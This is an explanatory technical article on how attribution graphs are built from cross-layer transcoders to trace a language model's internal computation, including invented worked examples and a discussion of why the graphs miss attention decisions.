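# Attribution graphs in a production language model, and what they miss about the geometry of its representations

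## What are attribution graphs for?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps by which a language model produces a particular output on a particular prompt. Most of its nodes represent properties of the text that researchers can recognise in the model's internal activity, such as "this text concerns Texas" or "this line is nearly full", and its arrows represent the effect of one node on another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts that people can understand. People design a language model's training procedure but not the mechanisms that training produces, so researchers cannot tell from a correct answer alone how the model reached it. The model may have inferred the answer in several steps or recalled a similar sentence from its training data.

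Line breaking is a good example. Source code, old e-mails and scanned court rulings often keep to a fixed line width. A model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends, although its input is only a sequence of numbers, with no picture of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, the lines run to at most 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Only eight characters remain, and the word needs nine, including the space before it. Haiku correctly predicts a newline. The attribution graph for this prompt contains nodes for the position in the line and for the width of the previous line. These feed into nodes for the distance to the limit, which combine with nodes for the planned next word to promote the newline. The graph shows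 which variables the calculation uses, but researchers needed other methods to find that the model represents its counts along curves.

### The parts of a transformer

Haiku is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position it maintains a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers exchange information. Since layers only add to it, its value at any depth is the sum of the token's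 initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This makes it easier to divide a later result among its earlier causes.

Transformers have two kinds of layer, and they alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") process each position separately, by means of neurons that each take a weighted sum of the residual stream and pass it through a nonlinear function. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position, a pair of layers updates it in two steps:

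$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over the attention heads, the components of an attention layer, which work in parallel. Each head does two jobs that Elhage and colleagues showed how to study separately. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head looks. It gives each earlier position $j$ a score relative to the current position $i$,

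$$x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$$

and a function called the softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, the attention pattern. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the places where it looks: the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream at the current position. If a researcher records the attention pattern on a prompt and then holds it fixed, everything left in the head is linear. Attribution graphs depend on this trick, and the price is that they do not explain why a head looked where it did.

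After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An attribution graph works backwards from one or a few of these logits.

### Neurons and features

Neurons are the obvious nodes for such a diagram, and the early work on image models used them. But many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An arrow into or out of such a neuron is hard to interpret.

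The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as arrows to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can tolerate that error as long as the features rarely occur together. Superposition works better in larger spaces, because $n$ dimensions hold only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially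 with $n$.

If large models use superposition as toy models do, a single concept is spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. The question is again in dispute. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic cases, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features that replaced them.

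Those learned features come from a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. The basic version is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the amount of activity in the list. Each entry is a feature, with an encoder vector that determines how strongly it responds to an activation and a decoder vector that gives the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, where they often see a pattern, such as a particular word, a sentiment or a step in an argument.

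An SAE describes what a model represents at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer turns one representation into the next. Connecting a feature before the layer to a feature after it requires tracing through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the resulting estimate holds only for that input. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that the influence of one transcoder feature on a later one splits into the earlier feature's activity on the prompt and a fixed number that depends only on the weights. The transcoder features were also no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers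 judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

The same feature often persists through many layers, so separate dictionaries for each layer contain repeated copies of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies a similar idea to the MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic's first graphs of Haiku use a CLT with 30 million features, while the line-breaking study uses a crosscoder with 10 million.

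### What probes and patches can establish

The two most common ways of looking inside models before attribution graphs remain indispensable. One is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a model's activations, such as the state of a board game or the date of an event. If the probe works on new text, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the model may not use it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites an apparent example from another group, which found that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape in a model's activations but that this shape plays no causal role.

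Patching tests whether a model uses a particular part of its activations. The researcher replaces that part during a run, often with activations from a different prompt, and watches the output. Suppose a prompt asks which month comes two months after June, and the researcher replaces the activations for June with those for March. If the answer changes from August to May, the model was using what the researcher replaced. The result may not hold for inputs that weren't tested. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a patch showing that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. On other inputs, English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish feature might be active without activating it. One patch cannot rule out either possibility.

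Both tools also require a starting guess, because someone has to choose which quantity to probe for or which activations to replace. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint review by several research groups, call such methods supervised and contrast them with unsupervised methods, which generate hypotheses. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried using only probing and patching, to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. They later realised that they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

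An attribution graph requires no such guess, because it starts with all the features that are active on a prompt and picks out those with a large influence on the output. Researchers build the graph from a substitute model in which features replace the MLP neurons, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or activate those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

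### Features that form a curve

Some quantities do not fit well with the description of a feature used so far, a single direction with more or less activity along it. If a model stored the months along a straight line, December and January would lie at opposite ends. On a circle they are neighbours, and adding a number of months becomes a rotation. Engels and colleagues found such circles in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the months in calendar order around one and the days of the week in order around another. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results indicate that these models use them to do arithmetic with months and weekdays.

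A circle of this kind is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space where position encodes the value of a continuous variable. A circle needs at least two dimensions, but a two-dimensional representation can also be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might count as two features under this definition, since they could vary independently.

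They found the circles indirectly, by grouping SAE features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions, reconstructing the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shape. An SAE doesn't mark a circle as a unit. Its sparsity penalty discourages describing the circle with two coordinates that are always active, so the SAE tends to learn several features at different points around the circle, and the circle appears only when those features are combined.

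It is less certain that such a circle is a continuous curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a closed curve through the positions of the seven weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the model's activation along it in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had reported that early and late times of day shift a weekday towards its neighbours, which would give the positions between weekdays a meaning. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The twelve months may well behave the same way.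 A character count is a better candidate for a real curve because it has many closely spaced values, but it would still take evidence to show that the positions between those values are meaningful.

### From toy transformers to a production model

The method grew out of work on far smaller networks. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, because they had had much less success understanding MLP layers. Transcoders made it easier to trace circuits through these layers, and in 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues used them to do so in the smallest version of GPT-2. Two companion papers from Anthropic followed in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explained how to build attribution graphs and tried them on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey,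 Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Haiku was a production model, meaning one that a company offers to its customers rather than one that researchers train to study. Anthropic released it in October 2024 as the lightweight model in its range and has since replaced it. It matters here because it was a capable commercial system that could, for example, plan a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and the examples they published are successes.

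In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that let outside researchers use the method on models with public weights, at first Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship programme, wrote the library, and the group Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate a graph for their own prompt. The non-profit EleutherAI independently released another library, and the company Goodfire built a version for internal use. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review to which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath contributed. These replications reproduced many of the original findings, but on small models, whose behaviours are often less interesting than Haiku's.

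## How is an attribution graph built?

To build attribution graphs, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate the MLP layers of the model under study. This takes a lot of compute, but they do it only once per model. For each prompt, they then follow several steps that take much less compute. They rewrite the model in terms of the CLT's features, calculate how strongly the active features affect each other, and discard whatever has little effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues devised this procedure, and later implementations follow it closely.

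### The cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has as many layers as the model, and each layer has its own features. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at one token position, as the MLP at layer $\ell$ receives it. The activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature, so each number in the product measures how far the residual stream points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a weak match doesn't activate the feature. A threshold above zero may not be essential. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT for GPT-2 Small that uses an ordinary ReLU, which sets only negative numbers to zero, and still has interpretable features.

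The CLT then estimates the output of each MLP from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the decoder vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ contribute to layer $\ell$. In a model with 18 layers, a feature at layer 3 has 16 decoder vectors, one for its own layer and one for each of the 15 layers after it. These vectors can point in different directions, but the same activation scales all of them.

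Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The sparsity penalty discourages the CLT from using many features at once:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

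Tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. The factor $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, without changing the reconstruction. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and $c$ sets how soon tanh levels off.

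A large CLT can also end up with features that never activate. To counter this, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) adds a third term to the loss. The term grows as a feature's input falls further below a set level, which pushes inactive features towards activating.

Ameisen and colleagues trained the 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on roughly 16 billion tokens. On an average token, about 235 of its features are active. A university group can train a much smaller CLT. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. For a model with $n$ layers, a CLT has about $n/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, with the same number of features.

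Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make the graphs shorter. In many transformers the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a separate feature. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaced them all with features at layer 1.

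This simplification may hide real interactions between features. The per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, but the CLT graph doesn't show this. If the same interaction occurs in the original model, the CLT graph describes the wrong mechanism. Per-layer transcoders remain a workable alternative, and the rest of the procedure is the same for them.

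### The local replacement model

Researchers can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, which substitutes the CLT's estimates for all the MLP outputs and leaves the attention layers unchanged. This model can run on any text, but errors accumulate from layer to layer, and its most likely next token often differs from the original model's.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, and fix every attention pattern and normalization denominator at its recorded value. The normalization denominator is the measure of overall size by which a transformer divides the residual stream before passing it to each layer. Finally, they correct the CLT's estimates by adding an error term, $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, at every layer and token position, which is exactly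 the CLT's error there on this prompt.

For the prompt it was built on, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. If the prompt changes, the recorded error terms no longer fit.

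What researchers gain from the frozen parts is linearity. Consider everything that can happen to a feature's contribution on its way to a later feature:

- The residual stream carries it forward by addition, which is linear.
- An attention head may copy it to another position. With the attention weights fixed, doubling the contribution doubles what arrives, whereas in the original model the same change could also alter the weights.
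- Normalization divides it by a constant. Some models also subtract the mean of the vector's entries first, which needs no freezing. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to an image generator, recomputes the mean for each run and freezes only the divisor.
- An MLP would transform it nonlinearly, but the CLT has taken the MLPs' place. An effect that would have passed through an MLP now passes through another feature, and the graph treats it as two separate steps.

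The only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature. Before that threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and researchers can calculate each contribution exactly.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- Input nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, each represented by its initial vector (its embedding).
- Feature nodes stand for active features. A feature that is active at three token positions gives three nodes.
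- Error nodes stand for the error terms. There is one for each layer and token position, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. They affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from.
- Output nodes stand for the logits of likely next tokens. The open library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.

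An edge from one node to another gives the direct effect of the first on the second. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, its weight is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The formula begins with $a_s$, the activation of the source. Inside the sum, $J$ is applied to each of the source's decoder vectors, and a dot product with the target's encoder vector measures how much of the result the target picks up. $J$ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ would change the stream at the target's position and layer, with the frozen parts held constant. $J$ sums the effects of every route between the two. Along each route, a step through the residual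 stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through an attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that the sum over layers is necessary because a CLT feature contributes to several MLP outputs, each of which may affect the target. The sum ends before $\ell_t$ because the target reads the residual stream before the MLP at its own layer adds its output.

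Edges from input and error nodes follow the same pattern, with the embedding or the error vector in place of the activation and decoders. For an edge into an output node, the token's unembedding vector, which the model uses to calculate that token's logit, replaces the encoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) first subtracts the average unembedding vector, so that the edge measures a node's effect on this token's logit relative to the average logit across all tokens.

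Because everything between the features is linear, the edges into a feature account for its whole input:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}, \qquad a_t = \text{JumpReLU}(h_t)$$

If the CLT has bias terms, they add a constant to $h_t$.

Software computes these edges with backward passes, the same type of calculation that produces gradients during training. One pass from a target node gives the edges from all its sources. Long prompts activate many features, so Hanna and Ameisen calculate incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential. With per-layer transcoders, this takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

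A single graph for all prompts would be even more useful. For effects that travel only through the residual stream, the fixed number that Dunefsky and colleagues separated from a feature's activity, also called a virtual weight, is the same on every prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, and Ameisen and colleagues found that features that never occur together can have large virtual weights between them. These connections don't appear in a graph for a single prompt, because at least one of the two features is inactive.

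### A small invented graph

Suppose a two-layer model receives the two tokens "French capital" and predicts "Paris". Three features are active: "France" at the first token and "capital city" at the second, both in layer 1, and "say Paris" at the second token in layer 2. Each feature has a threshold of 1, and the CLT makes no errors, so there are no error nodes.

The "French" token gives the "France" feature an input of 2.0, and the "capital" token gives the "capital city" feature an input of 3.0. Both inputs exceed the threshold, so each feature's activation equals its input.

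The "France" feature can reach "say Paris" only through an attention head, since the two are at different positions. Say that the head's OV matrix turns the decoder vector of "France" into a vector whose dot product with the encoder of "say Paris" is 1.6, and that the head's attention weight on the first token is 0.5. One unit of "France" then adds 0.8 to the input of "say Paris", and the edge is 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6. The other edges come about in the same way:

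| Source | Target | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" (token) | "France" | 2.0 | 1.000 |
| "capital" (token) | "capital city" | 3.0 | 1.000 |
| "France" | "say Paris" | 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.500 |
| "capital city" | "say Paris" | 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.375 |
| "capital" (token) | "say Paris" | −0.4 | 0.125 |
| "say Paris" | Paris (output) | 2.4 × 1.25 = 3.0 | 0.750 |
| "France" | Paris (output) | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.250 |

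The input to "say Paris" is the sum of its incoming edges, 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 2.4. This is above the threshold, so its activation is also 2.4. Pruning will use the last column, which ignores the signs of the edges.

Edges measure how much each feature contributed on this prompt, which isn't always enough to work out what would happen if a feature were absent. In the example, "France" contributes 1.6 of the 2.4 that "say Paris" receives. Without "France", the remaining 0.8 would be below the threshold, so the activation of "say Paris" would be zero, not 0.8. To find out how a change would affect the model, researchers have to change the activations and run it again.

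### Influence and pruning

Real graphs are far too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all possible paths, however many steps they take. They ignore the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total going into its target, which gives the shares in the last column above. These shares form a matrix $A$ with one row per target and one column per source. (It has nothing to do with the attention weights $A_{ij}$.) The matrix of indirect influence is

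$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the paths with one edge, $A^2$ those with two, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The graph has no loops, so there is a longest path, and all the terms beyond it are zero.

In the invented graph, "France" affects the output along two paths. The direct path has a strength of 0.25, and the path through "say Paris" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so the total influence of "France" is 0.625. "Capital city" affects the output only through "say Paris", so its influence is 0.375 × 0.75 ≈ 0.28. When a graph has several output nodes, a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens.

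Pruning ranks the nodes by this score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that account for about 98% of that total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

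In the invented graph, "capital city" has the lowest score and would be pruned first, even though it supplies half of the net input to "say Paris". Absolute values cause part of this distortion, because the suppressing edge from the "capital" token also counts as influence. Pruning can therefore remove a step that a person would want in the explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score. It gives the fraction of the nodes' inputs that comes from nodes the graph accounts for, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. Error nodes count against the score, and so does everything that pruning removed. They tried four node thresholds on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

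| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, a person can look at every node individually, but 30% of the weighted input is unexplained. Keeping 95% of the influence would cut that to 13% and leave more than four times as many nodes to look at.

### Supernodes

Even a graph with 55 nodes has a lot of repetition. In the acronym example below, three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt all that matters is that it starts with a D. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Researchers combine such features into a labeled supernode. The boxes in published diagrams are usually supernodes.

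Grouping features requires judgement. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on which similarity matters to their claim. They want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate grouping by clustering decoder vectors or the graph's connections, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later attempt, which selects the most influential features and groups them using their activity on several prompts.

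An edge between two supernodes summarises many edges between individual features. For each feature in the target group, Ameisen and colleagues add up the shares of its input that come from the source group. They then average these sums over the target group, giving more weight to features that receive much of their input from outside their own group.

### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym. The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate token, which makes "DAG" a single token, so the model must output all three letters at once.

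The three main paths in the simplified graph start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any other letters. "Digital" and "Analytics" also lead to a "say DA_" group. These groups feed into "say DAG", which promotes the output. The words and the letters are at different token positions, so the edges between them pass through attention heads. Each group also has a direct edge to the output, like "France" in the invented graph.

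Another group of features responds to being inside an acronym, and a further group responds to an N at the start of one. They help explain why the model writes an acronym at all and why it doesn't repeat the N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out.

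The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. To test whether it also holds for the original model, Ameisen and colleagues suppress one supernode at a time in the original and observe the effect on the others. They do this by altering the MLP outputs, which is difficult because each CLT feature contributes to many layers. Subtracting a feature's contribution at each layer as the model runs might count some of the effect twice, since a change at layer 2 can already alter the MLP output at layer 3.

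Their solution is constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature had a different activation. During the run, they hold the outputs at these values. MLPs after the last layer in the range run normally and can respond to the change. Attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout, as they do in the graph.

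The choice of range affects the result. The "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through the "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are at layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, the patch holds fixed the features that should pass the effect on. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range after each change. This captures the indirect effects, but errors build up because the CLT has to encode and decode the activations repeatedly.

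In the acronym experiments, the researchers multiplied the activations in a supernode by −1, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. When they suppressed the features for a word, the features for its initial weakened. The "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

The direct effects in these results are weak evidence. With attention frozen, the effect of one feature's decoders on the next feature's encoder is a fixed linear quantity, so a patch is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. The real test is the effect on features two or more steps away and on the output, because that effect has to pass through the original model's MLPs.

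The researchers also had some freedom in setting up the test. For each supernode, they used the end layer that gave the largest drop in the output. Suppressing "say _A" at a strength of −1 had a minor effect on the output, and they had to increase the strength to −5 to see a clear one. They attribute this partly to "say _A" containing a single feature, while "say D_" contains six. The experiments therefore support the direction of the arrows better than their exact weights.

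Replacing one group of features with another is a more demanding test, since the graph then has to predict a specific new answer. Hanna and colleagues did this with Gemma-2 2B, which completes "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contains a group of Texas features, and the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland contains California features. They used a constrained patch over layers 16 to 21 to multiply the Texas features by −4 and raise the California features to ten times their original value. The most likely answer changed to "Sacramento", with a probability of 30%, while "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. Such large multipliers are common in these experiments, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that researchers need them because a patch reaches only part of the mechanism, even when the graph has identified the right features.

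## Why do the graphs miss how attention is decided?

An attribution graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what the heads carried from one token position to another (the job of their OV circuits) but not why they attended to the position they read from (the job of their QK circuits). It also adds up the contributions of all the heads, so a reader can't tell which heads produced an edge.

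This omission matters little when the interesting steps happen in the MLP layers, and Ameisen and colleagues focused on such cases in their published examples. They found that it made their graphs essentially useless on many other prompts.

### Two graphs without the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word occurred earlier. The graph doesn't explain why the model copied "Sally" rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting".

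The likely explanation is induction, a mechanism researchers already knew about. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and then "Aunt" again, an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copies it. The head can find "Sally" because a head in an earlier layer has already moved the information "the previous token was Aunt" to that position. Older methods had uncovered this mechanism in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a step backwards.

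Their other example is a multiple-choice question that asks what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from the "B" token and from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed they were crucial. They guessed that the model copies "B" to the tokens of "1945" and marks those tokens as the correct answer. At the end of the prompt, attention heads would then attend to the marked tokens and retrieve the "B". In this account, the mark affects the output by attracting attention, and attribution graphs have no edges for that kind of effect.

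### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a way to fill this gap. Its QK attributions explain a head's attention score for a pair of positions, before the softmax. The score is a bilinear function of the residual stream at the two positions, so it is linear in one when the other is fixed.

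Let $i$ be the query position, from which the head attends, and $j$ the key position, to which it attends. A dictionary of features describes the residual stream at each as a sum:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a d_a + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c g_c d_c + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $f_a$ and $g_c$ are the activations of the features at the two positions, $d_a$ and $d_c$ are their decoder vectors, $b$ is the dictionary's constant bias, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Multiplying out the score gives

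$$x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a\, g_c \left(d_a^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, d_c\right) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum covers one pair of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. The expression in brackets depends only on weights, so it is the same on every prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes it as a potential for attention, which the two features' activations scale. The pair, bias and error terms add up exactly to the score. Real models also divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension, and many rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score also depends on the distance between the tokens.

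Suppose two features are active at the second "Aunt" and two at "Sally", with no bias or error. The activations are in brackets, and the last factor in each cell is the fixed coefficient of the pair:

| Query side ("Aunt") | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | Key side: "first name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "current word is Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "a name comes next" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

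The four cells add up to a score of 4.3, most of which comes from the match between "Aunt" and the name of an aunt. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key side lowers the score to 1.6. If the only other token the head can attend to is "sad", with a score of 1.3, the softmax puts 95% of the attention on "Sally" before the removal and 57% after it.

Real scores have many more terms. Haiku's CLT has an average of 235 active features per position. With that many at each position, one head has 55,225 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already split scores this way in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, tracing which SAE features form an important attention score. There was still no systematic way to find the heads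 that matter for a given graph.

### Joining the scores to the graph

It is hard to tell which heads produced an edge in a CLT graph, because the edge may span many layers and pass through a chain of heads. If each layer has 12 heads, an edge can cross it in 13 ways, through any one of the heads or directly along the residual stream. Across five layers, that gives more than 370,000 routes, not counting the choice of intermediate positions.

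Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by giving up the transcoder. They train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through one head after another. Several heads in the same layer may still contribute side by side. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is its head loading:

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

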